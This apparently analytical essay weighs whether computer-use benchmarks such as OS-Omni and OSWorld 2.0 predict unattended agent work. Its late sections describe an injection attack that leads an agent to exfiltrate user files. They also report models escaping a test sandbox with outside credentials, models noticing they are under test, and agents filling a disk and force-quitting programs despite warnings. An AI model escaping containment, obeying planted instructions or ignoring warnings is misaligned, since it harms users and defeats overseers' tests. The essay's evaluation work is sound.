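OSWorld's tasks all run on Linux, so a high score can't show whether an agent can handle other systems. OS-Omni, whose first results Shen and colleagues published in November, is a much better test of that ability. It has 48 tasks on each of six platforms, plus 12 workflows in which the agent uses a desktop computer and operates an Android phone through a window on the screen. The table shows success rates for people and for the three best models.

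| | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

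The average gives the 12 workflows as much weight as each set of 48 tasks, which favors Opus 5.5. If every task counts equally, the two models are effectively tied, with GPT-6 Astra solving 201 of the 300 tasks and Opus 5.5 solving 200.

All three models beat people on Linux and fell far behind them on Apple's systems. With 48 tasks per platform, Opus 5.5's iOS score has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the model trails people by 33.5 points. Its lead on Linux barely exceeds the margin of error, but Gemini's 21-point lead there is too large to be luck. People scored between 72.6% and 79.8% on all six platforms, so the drop on Apple's systems is specific to the models. Human scores were this even partly because the designers had tried to make the tasks equally long for a human user.

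The iOS tasks require taps and swipes, so they don't test keyboard use. macOS is a fairer comparison because the agents used the same keyboard and mouse commands there as on Linux. Opus 5.5 scored 31 points lower on macOS than on Linux, and Gemini scored 56 points lower. The models have probably practiced much more on Linux, which developers can copy freely, while macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware. On Windows, the agents also had instructions not to open a terminal, which ruled out many of the scripted solutions that agents use on OSWorld.

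The standard test of computer use runs on Linux, the system where models do best, but most office workers presumably use Windows. Shen and colleagues cite figures from March that give Windows 60.8% of desktop web traffic, macOS 14.8% and Linux 3.2%. If the scores on each system are weighted by that traffic, Gemini 4 Argon averages about 56%, even though it solved 96% of the Linux tasks. Opus 5.5 averages 62% and people 79%. Web traffic is only a rough guide to which systems people use for work.

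The choice of tasks also limits the result. Of OS-Omni's 300 tasks, 138 are daily-life tasks and only 59 are professional ones, although some of the 53 tasks that use several programs may also resemble office work. The argument that digital work is important rests on wages, but people do many of these tasks in their free time. In 180 of the tasks, the agent uses programs that the designers built, such as an imitation bank and an imitation shop. This was a sensible way to keep an experimental agent from spending real money, but the imitations leave out some of the unexpected things that happen in real programs.

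Each task also had to have a result that a program could check. Shen and colleagues could write a program to check whether an agent put the right goods in a shopping cart, but not whether it negotiated a good contract, calmed an angry customer or hired the better of two candidates. Nearly every benchmark with automatic scoring has this bias toward checkable tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

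Testing the same programs in new ways can also expose gaps. *OSExpert* (2026) presents 113 tasks, some in GIMP and LibreOffice, which OSWorld also uses, but its tasks are more complex and each combines more skills. Existing agents succeeded on only about 10% of the long tasks. That was in March, so current models would probably do much better, but an agent that does well on simple tasks in a program may still be unable to do a professional's work in it.

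One reply is that every test is a sample. A driving examiner doesn't take learners down every road in the country. That's true, but a sample supports a conclusion about the whole range only if the tester chooses it without favoring the easy or convenient parts. Ng thinks developers tune models to published test sets, at least indirectly. Ng's test deals with this one source of bias because the judge doesn't reveal the work in advance.

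It leaves open how many jobs a model should be tested on. A model that passes as a call center operator may be a bad bookkeeper. Suppose judges pick jobs at random from all remote work. A model that can do only a share *p* of those jobs would pass *n* in a row with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a share below 90% with 95% confidence, 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> must be under 0.05, so the model has to pass at least 29 jobs in a row. At several days per job, this would be expensive, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

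### When a tie isn't comparable ability

A model can beat people at a task without having their range of abilities. To try out Universe, OpenAI trained an agent for an hour on a fast version of the video game Pong. The agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21, while people scored −11 because the game was too fast for them. The agent used the same interface as the people but could only play Pong.

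The score also depends on how much practice the human participants have had. OS-Omni's participants, like the students who set the OSWorld baseline, had basic computer skills and hadn't seen the tasks before, so matching them shows only that the model is about as good as a newcomer. Ng avoids this problem by comparing the machine with a skilled professional.

Success rates also don't show how people and agents differ in speed. People took an average of 201 seconds per OS-Omni task. On most tasks, the agents had up to 300 steps of up to 180 seconds each, so a run could last 15 hours and still count as a success. Current models are much faster, but a comparison should still give both times. Step counts aren't a good substitute, because people needed the most steps on macOS (89) but finished fastest there (165 seconds), while Android took them only 46 steps but 207 seconds.

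Turing saw that comparing machines with people could also be unfair to the machines. A person pretending to be a machine would fail at once because of slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might fail to pass as a person because its thinking looks nothing like human thought. Ng says that programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's game. A test of work is better in this respect because it doesn't reward a machine for copying human weaknesses.

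For the tasks in the test, and others very like them, none of this matters if the work gets done. An employer who needs spreadsheets filled in can use whichever worker does it well.

When a job applicant does well on a one-hour spreadsheet exercise, the employer can infer that the applicant could also learn the company's invoicing program, because those skills usually go together in people. A model's score is weaker evidence about tasks that weren't in the test, because its skills don't necessarily go together in the same way. On OS-Omni's six platforms, human scores vary by 7 points, while Opus 5.5's vary by 44 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 77. Someone who knew only that Gemini had solved 96% of the Linux tasks, and reasoned about it as they would about a person, would have badly overestimated its performance on a Mac.

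Shen and colleagues note that people and agents have difficulty with different tasks. People are slow at repetitive data entry but cope well with small changes in an interface. Agents can be quick when the goal is obvious, but struggle with crowded screens and with tasks that require checking that a file was saved.

### A strange keyboard and a perfect tool

An experienced tax adviser could fail to file a complicated return if she had to use a blank keyboard with the letters in an unfamiliar order. She would know what to enter, but she would keep hitting the wrong keys and run out of time. Her failure would be no reason to doubt her knowledge of tax, since she would have finished with her usual keyboard or a few weeks of practice.

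A model that is bad at planning could still get every trip right if its tool had a single command, `plan_trip`, that compared fares, ruled out impossible connections and booked the tickets. The model would only have to pass on the user's destination and dates, so its perfect score would be due to the people who wrote the tool. If it had to use the airlines' websites instead, it might book a connecting flight that leaves before the first one lands.

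We learn little about the ability in question from a failure in the first case or a success in the second. Keyboard tests are more like the first case, because the keyboard can get in the way but can't do the planning. A success is then strong evidence of that ability, unless the agent found something like the perfect tool along the way.

Suppose an agent passes a test if it both plans well and is fluent with the interface, and fails otherwise. Before the test, it has a 50% chance of having each skill, independently of the other. An agent that passes must plan well, but one that fails still has a one in three chance of planning well, because it may lack only fluency. The table also covers an agent that is 90% likely to be fluent, and a test that passes one in five of the agents that should fail, because they take a shortcut or the checker misses errors.

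| Chance that the agent is fluent | Undeserved passes | Good planner, if it passes | Good planner, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 100% | 33% |
| 50% | One in five | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | None | 100% | 9% |
| 90% | One in five | 82% | 9% |

An agent's success on a test is less informative if the agent can bypass the interface with shortcuts. Its failures reveal more about its other abilities when it is already fluent with the controls. If a leading model fails a Linux task, for example, poor planning is a likely cause, because the model has shown that it can operate Linux programs. The controls are a more plausible explanation when it fails on an iPhone or in a keyboard-only condition, like the one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's successes fell by nearly half.

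Turing relied on the same asymmetry. He accepted that his game might be unfair to a machine that thinks differently from a person, and called this a very strong objection. But he wrote that if a machine played the game well anyway, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

However, the asymmetry holds only for a claim about one ability, such as planning. General agency includes coping with unfamiliar environments, so a failure caused by the controls counts against it. The tax adviser's bad hour is evidence against the claim that she can prepare a return on any computer, even though it isn't evidence against her knowledge of tax. Opus 5.5's 54.2% on macOS is likewise evidence against general agency over digital work, even if the model planned every task perfectly, and no number of successes on Linux would offset it.

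Being fluent with an interface isn't enough for professional work either. Dong and colleagues point out that an action can look right on the screen and still break something the screen doesn't show. For example, an agent might type the correct total at the bottom of a budget instead of a formula. The sheet looks fine until somebody changes a figure and the total stays the same. To avoid this, the agent has to know how accountants use spreadsheets as well as how to find the right cell.

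### Doing a task and holding a job

In all of these benchmarks, somebody else chooses the goal. The agent may have to work out the steps, and in ARC-AGI-3 even what counts as winning, but it never has to decide what is worth doing. Office workers often have to make that decision. Suppose a supplier has started sending each invoice twice. A benchmark task might be to find and mark the duplicates, but by then someone has already noticed the problem, judged that it mattered and decided how to respond. An agent that completes this task might have paid every duplicate if it had been told to process the month's invoices.

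An agent can have general agency without choosing its own ultimate goals. Most employers wouldn't want it to choose them, but they would want it to notice when an instruction no longer serves its purpose and to know when to ask. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out delegated work, treats using an interface as only one part of a job. An agent also has to find out what it is allowed to do, what other work depends on its own, and when its responsibility ends, and some of this information never appears on the screen.

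Most computer-use tests also leave out learning on the job, which was central to several proposals that people might cite in favor of such tests. OpenAI said it wanted Universe to lead to an agent that used its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, and it planned a separate benchmark to measure that. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier and hadn't read any of the company's documents. Ng's test begins with a training period for the same reason.

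Zhu and Cai warn against treating an agent's persistence as a single ability. An agent can remember a conversation, resume an interrupted task, recall events from earlier tasks, or reuse a learned procedure, and it may be able to do any one of these without the others. It can also become more powerful without gaining skill, by keeping a password or permission after the task that required it ends.

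OS-Omni, like OSWorld, restores every machine to a clean state before each task, so an agent that struggled with a Mac's menus in one task gets no benefit from that experience in the next. Researchers could measure learning with the existing tasks by giving an agent half of the macOS ones, letting it keep notes, and comparing its score on the other half with that of the same model starting fresh. With only 24 tasks left for the comparison, they would need a large improvement or many repeated runs to detect a difference. But the result would be better evidence of whether a model could learn a job through experience than a gain of a few points on Linux would be.

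## From test scores to autonomous operation in the real world

Employers who give an agent a job usually hope to stop watching it. Autonomous operation means that an agent works toward a goal on a real computer without a person approving its steps or checking each result. Suppose a company leaves an agent to process travel claims overnight, and nobody looks at the results until morning. The work takes hours, and at nine in the evening a manager emails a new spending limit. One claim lacks a receipt, and a PDF from a stranger may contain text written to misdirect the agent. If the agent sends a wrong payment, the money is hard to get back.

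OSWorld leaves out nearly all of this, and its successor adds some of it.

| What unattended work adds | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Long jobs | About two minutes for a person | About 1.6 hours for a person |
| Changing circumstances | None planned | Updates during 10 of 108 tasks |
| Missing information | The agent has to guess or give up | A simulated user answers questions |
| No reset | A fresh machine for every task | The same |
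| Costly mistakes | No real losses | No real losses, but separate safety reports |
| Hostile content | None planned | Not among its ten labeled difficulties |
| Nobody watching | A program checks every result | The same, with a judging model for some points |

Benchmark runs are already unattended in the narrow sense that nobody steps in, but a checker inspects every result afterwards. In a real job, a mistake may go unnoticed until it causes trouble.

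### A travel claim that changes halfway through

The 108 workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the original benchmark. Nearly 70% take more than an hour. XLANG Lab built 31 imitation websites for the workflows, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, and filled them with records whose names, dates and amounts are consistent.

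In one task, the user asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim. The company's guide to account codes is open on the screen. The receipts and tickets are in the user's email, the charges are in bank records, and the employee details are in an old report. While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence doesn't match, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and may reveal only the facts the designers gave it for that task.

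These features make the benchmark more like real work, but it tests some of them on very few tasks. The situation changes partway through ten tasks, and only six depend on the agent asking a question, so a model's result on those six is weak evidence of whether it asks when it should.

The tasks also imitate professional work instead of being drawn from it. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning each program from tutorials and manuals. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do on a large scale. Two other annotators then worked through every task in full to check that it was possible and that the scoring made sense.

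Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints. A scoring program checks them, in any order, against the machine's final state. The partial score is the share of the available points that the agent earns, and a task counts as fully completed only if every checkpoint passes. A judging model awards 11.53% of the points, for things a program can't easily check, such as whether an email suits the situation.

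### Full completion and partial credit

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

Strict scoring, under which a single missed checkpoint out of 27 fails the task, explains only part of the low completion rate. An agent that passed each checkpoint 94% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 19% of the tasks, close to the actual rate, but its partial score would be 94%. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, and on the tasks it didn't complete, it earned only about 43% of the credit on average.

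Raising the step limit helped only some models. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, which Snorkel AI hosts, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13% at 300, then gained less than one percentage point at 500. With a high limit, the agents mostly failed because they treated unfinished tasks as complete or got stuck.

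Running the agents was expensive too. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or a little under $200 per completed task. These figures don't include the time a person would need to check which attempts had succeeded.

In XLANG Lab's comparison, success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

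### What the agents lost track of

The agents could usually click the right button or write the right code. They did worst when a task depended on information that the instruction didn't contain, or that changed after they had read it.

In one task, agents had to add approved purchases to an order form while the rules changed. A message in the team chat replaced one rule while the agent was handling a different request, and someone later corrected the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to keep working from the first version, and later messages often didn't lead them to revise decisions that were already part of the plan.

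In a visa task, the application needs financial evidence that isn't on the computer. The agent can ask the simulated user for it, but weaker agents submitted the form incomplete.

Agents also lost details as a run went on. In the travel claim, Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence through a long series of windows, but the daily allowances and attachments in the report it submitted were wrong. XLANG Lab's researchers attribute this to storing the state of the task only in the model's own condensed reasoning, which can omit early facts.

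Few agents caught their own mistakes. Every model examined spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them, even though the agents failed most of the tasks. In one video-editing task, they recreated roughly what the finished video should look like without building the timeline that defined the transitions.

Short tasks could also be hard for agents. XLANG Lab classed tasks as easy for people if they took under 30 minutes. The published percentages fit nine such tasks. Agents found one of them easy, four moderately hard and four hard. Some depended on timing, like the hotel website's moving pop-up, and others on judging an image or video. Nine tasks are too few for the exact shares to mean much, but an agent that sees the screen only as a series of stills may be unable to do a task that takes a person a few minutes.

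A better harness helps with some of these problems. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task and chooses the next piece of work. An executor does that piece with a fresh memory. An auditor, which can look at the machine but not change it, reports what actually happened. The manager marks a piece as done only if the auditor confirms it.

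With this arrangement, Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate on a selection of OSWorld 2.0 tasks rose from 20.0% to 34.3%. Ma and colleagues report that the selection had 34 tasks, but the percentages fit 7 and 12 out of 35, a gain of about five tasks. The harness also had a separate executor for command-line work, so better record-keeping may not explain the whole gain. Still, the gain suggests that part of the June result was due to how the harness managed the model's memory.

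### The newest scores

Companies usually announce partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, which are much higher than full completion rates. Epoch AI charts the completion rates instead. The table lists the two measures separately. It combines leaderboard entries with company results collected by Steel, whose results page notes the conditions of each run.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Conditions |
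|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Leaderboard, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Leaderboard, same effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Leaderboard; Meta itself reports 32.0% and 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, only tasks that work offline |
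| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Google's best of three runs, offline tasks |

The leaderboard lists two very different results for Opus 5 without an explanation. Neither completion rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108. Since 43 out of 97 and 33 out of 105 would fit exactly, the two runs may have left out different tasks. They may also have used different versions of the benchmark, because XLANG Lab changed some tasks and grading between June and August. Anthropic's partial score for the model, averaged over five runs, is 70.6%, which is closer to the lower entry.

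Even the lower entry is a large improvement on the 20.6% from June, though a change in the benchmark could account for some of it. The best current models therefore complete roughly a third to a little under half of these workflows. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra aren't on the leaderboard yet, and both may do better.

The models are also faster. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of real response times, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is well under half what a person takes.

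### The same model on a Mac, with more tools

In OSWorld 2.0's main comparison, agents work from screenshots, but many people who leave an agent running also give it many other ways to control the computer. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that some users run around the clock on a Mac Mini, lets a model use a shell, control programs through AppleScript (Apple's scripting language) and follow a library of prewritten instructions called skills. One skill explains how to manage reminders with a command.

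*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with two other setups on 676 tasks in 25 Mac programs. One was a plain agent with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The other was Agent S3, which divides the work among several agents and doesn't use the recipes. Each attempt was limited to 50 steps, and a program checked the final state. The table shows average success rates on single attempts. The rows for tasks with and without a recipe leave out tasks where it was unclear whether there was one.

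| Model and tasks | Screen control alone | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| With a matching recipe | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Without a recipe | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all tasks | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| With a matching recipe | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| Without a recipe | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its recipes. The recipes explain its lead over Agent S3, which disappears for Claude on tasks without a recipe, but they explain much less of Claude's jump from 39.2% to 73.7%. Compared with screen control alone, OpenClaw raised Claude's success rate by 33.5 points on tasks with a recipe and by 29.4 points on tasks without one. Most of that gain must come from something else, probably the shell and scripting. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming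 a proving ground for AI agents* reports that the harness "lost its edge completely" without recipes, but that isn't true of Claude when the comparison is with screen control alone.

It is closer to the truth for GPT-5.4, which gained 10 points from OpenClaw on tasks with a recipe and lost 12 on tasks without one. The same tools can therefore make one model far more useful while hardly changing another's overall score. The difference between 89.4% and 45.6% overstates what the recipes contribute, because the tasks with recipes were easier to begin with. Even the plain screen agents did better on them.

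For an agent that repeats similar errands every day, consistency matters more than the average success rate. Claude in OpenClaw succeeded at least once in four attempts on 85.2% of the tasks, but all four times on only 58.6%. The four attempts were apparently at different versions of the same task. Fu and colleagues wrote 169 original tasks and turned each into four versions with different names, dates and wording, and all the repeated-attempt percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 169. If so, the agent completed every version of 99 tasks, some but not all versions of 45, and no version of 25.

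This makes the result more relevant to unattended work, because real errands also vary a little from day to day. If someone tried one of the 45 uneven tasks once, saw the agent succeed and then left it to run unattended, it would eventually fail. But the virtual Mac started fresh for each attempt, so the test doesn't measure what happens when an earlier mistake is still on the disk.

### Paid projects, long tasks and real users

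The *Remote Labor Index*, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, comes closer to paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken them about 29 hours each on average. People compared the agents' work with the freelancers' and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work. Manus, the best agent at the time, met that standard on six of the projects, or 2.5%.

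That result is more than a year old, so it's poor evidence about current models. The method is still useful because a client's acceptance covers qualities that a checker can't easily test, such as whether an animation looks professional. But it leaves out much of the risk of unattended work, because the agent delivers files that a person inspects before they have any effect.

Newer tests of professional work give much higher scores. *Agents' Last Exam* has long assignments from many professions, and agents can use a shell, code and the web as well as the screen. On the leaderboard that Snorkel AI displays, GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% of assignments and Fable 5.2 passes 46.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives Astra a lead of 5.5 points, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that this lead is in partial credit and that Fable's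 score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks. By pass rate, the two models are about equally good at finishing assignments, although OpenAI puts Astra's cost at about 5% of Fable's.

Scores vary widely between kinds of work. On MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best agent on Snorkel AI's list passes 15.8% of 101 tasks written by experts. On another test, about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. That figure is more useful for judging unattended work than an average over single attempts.

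METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, combines results on tasks of different lengths into a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's researchers fit a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *t* is the person's time, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

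Agents are reliable only on tasks much shorter than their horizon, so a long horizon doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for that long. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to 27 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take up to about two and a half minutes. The value of β differs between models and sets of tasks, but the gap is large for any plausible value.

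METR's best-known figures come mostly from software tasks. Ma and colleagues cite its finding that the horizon has doubled about every seven months, and about every four months for recent models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of around an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes on OSWorld and WebArena. METR suggested poor tools as a possible reason.

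The two-minute figure is out of date, since the best models now solve 86% of OSWorld's tasks. It is less clear whether the gap between computer use and software has closed. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, so their horizon on this kind of work was probably shorter than 45 minutes. The method also assumes that longer tasks tend to be harder. XLANG Lab's researchers concluded that this is only partly true of their tasks, because some short ones require quick reactions or careful looking.

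Agents can already work for days on coding tasks if they have enough subagents to help. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days. The system boots on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network.

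No score on a two-minute test would have predicted this. But it is a single success that the developer chose to publish, so it can't show how often such projects fail. Software also suits long unattended work because the agents could run a test after every change and undo any change that broke something, which isn't possible with a payment or an email to a customer.

A field study that followed unattended agents for weeks and counted their failures would be better evidence than any of these tests. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest is the three-week study by Kodandaram and colleagues, in which an agent completed about half of the commands blind users gave it. But those users were at the computer and could react when something went wrong.

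### Full disks and instructions from strangers

An agent that fails harmlessly wastes some time and money, but one that damages something along the way can cost more than it would ever have saved. OSWorld 2.0 therefore reports safety separately from the score. Its safety reports apply eight checks to the record of a run, so an agent can complete a task and still get a bad report.

In one run, an agent had to mix audio files on a machine with about 398 MB of free space. It noticed the shortage, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. In another, an agent met an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, repeatedly forced the program to quit, and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. A person at the desk would probably have stopped both agents. On a benchmark, the damage disappears with the virtual machine, but on an office computer the full disk could interrupt every later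 job.

Newer models cause fewer problems of this kind in OpenAI's tests. The company chose computer-use tasks likely to provoke misbehavior and ran several models in the same harness, without the protections its products normally have. Lower figures are better.

| Model | Rate of bad outcomes |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
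| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |

OpenAI designed this test and also makes the model that did best on it, so the comparison between companies deserves some caution. The difference between OpenAI's own two models is more convincing. Auto-review, a separate check that can refuse an agent's actions, cut the rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The older model with Auto-review was therefore almost as safe on this test as the newer one without it.

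Autonomous agents also have to deal with people who want to misuse them. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where the agent will read them, such as in hidden text on a web page. An agent processing invoices might find an instruction to send the user's files to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the page's text through the same input, so it has to work out which to obey.

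Defenses against this have improved a lot. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a result of zero out of 129 would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that met 100 hostile pages would have a 90% chance of obeying at least one. The actual rate may be far lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that. Attackers can also study a product after its release and try things that the testers didn't.

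A model may also behave differently when it suspects it's taking a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment they weren't supposed to leave. Most of the problems could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

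Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model, also stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests or both. Employers who let an agent use their accounts unsupervised need to know how it behaves when it treats the situation as real.

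### Errors in both directions

Benchmark scores can be too high or too low as estimates of what an agent could do unattended.

| How the test differs from real use | Effect on the estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are short | Too high | Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 |
| The score averages over single attempts | Too high for repeated work | Opus 4.6 averaged 73.7% in OpenClaw but managed all four versions of only 58.6% of tasks |
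| Every task starts on a clean machine | Too high | An agent that fills the disk pays no price in the next task |
| Side effects don't change the score | Too high | An agent can complete an OSWorld 2.0 task and still get a bad safety report |
| Nobody attacks the agent | Too high | Attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test |
| The agent has only a screen, mouse and keyboard | Too low | Opus 4.6 scored 39.2% that way and 73.7% in OpenClaw |
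| No second agent checks the work | Too low | Opus 4.7 rose from 20.0% to 34.3% with a manager and an auditor |
| The usual safeguards are off | Makes agents look less safe | Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% |

These errors affect different jobs, so they don't cancel out. A screen-only score probably underestimates an agent that sorts files every night through a shell and keeps a backup. The same score would overestimate an agent that answers customers' emails and issues refunds, since strangers write to it all day and it can't reverse a refund.

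Connectors are another advantage that screen-based tests leave out. A connector links an agent directly to a service such as a calendar or a customer database, so the agent doesn't have to navigate the service's web pages. But the tools that make an agent more capable than its test score can also make its mistakes more harmful. For example, a successful prompt injection is more damaging if the agent has a connector that can send email.

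The corrections also depend on the model. OpenClaw added 34.5 points to Claude Opus 4.6's score and 2.3 to GPT-5.4's, so adding the same allowance for better tools to both screen-only scores would have been wrong for at least one model.

### Whether the scores at least track progress

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all this and reply that a score is still useful if it rises as agents get better. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows whether a room is warming. On this view, OSWorld needn't measure autonomy as long as models that improve on it also improve at unattended work.

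Large differences in scores on short tasks seem to predict which model will do better on long ones. Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% on OSWorld-Verified, which has short tasks, and fully completed 4.6% of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Opus 4.8 scored ten points higher on OSWorld-Verified and completed more than four times as many of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

The short test stops being informative near the top of its scale. Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld in the comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, almost exactly what Opus 4.8 had scored on OSWorld-Verified. But Opus 5 completed between 31.4% and 44.3% of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 20.6% for Opus 4.8, an improvement the short test did not show.

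A harder test fixes this for a while. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, three models have scores on both OSWorld 2.0 and *Agents' Last Exam*, and they rank in the same order on both: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak support for the reply, because two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six.

In the Mac results, GPT-5.4 was 19 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with screen control alone, but Claude was 13 points ahead in OpenClaw. A buyer who chose by the screen-only score would have picked the worse model for OpenClaw, the harness that people leave running. So the scores can track the field's progress over a year or two and still mislead someone choosing between two models.

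Even a score that tracked progress perfectly wouldn't show when an agent is good enough to leave alone. That depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a success is worth *v*, an unnoticed failure costs *c*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. Leaving it alone pays off only if

*p* > *c* / (*v* + *c*)

If an unnoticed failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, as a wrong bank transfer might, an agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using. At 44.3%, the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, an agent is worth using only if the harm from a failure is less than about 80% of the benefit from a success. Collecting background reading might meet that condition, since a poor list of articles does little harm.

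The same agent can be worth using much sooner if somebody checks its work. If a job takes a person 96 minutes, checking the agent's result takes 20, and the agent succeeds 44.3% of the time, the person spends 20 minutes checking every result and does the whole job by hand in the other 55.7% of cases. That averages about 73 minutes, a saving of nearly a quarter. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore save time for someone who reviews all its work, but it would be a bad choice for the travel claims that nobody reads until morning.
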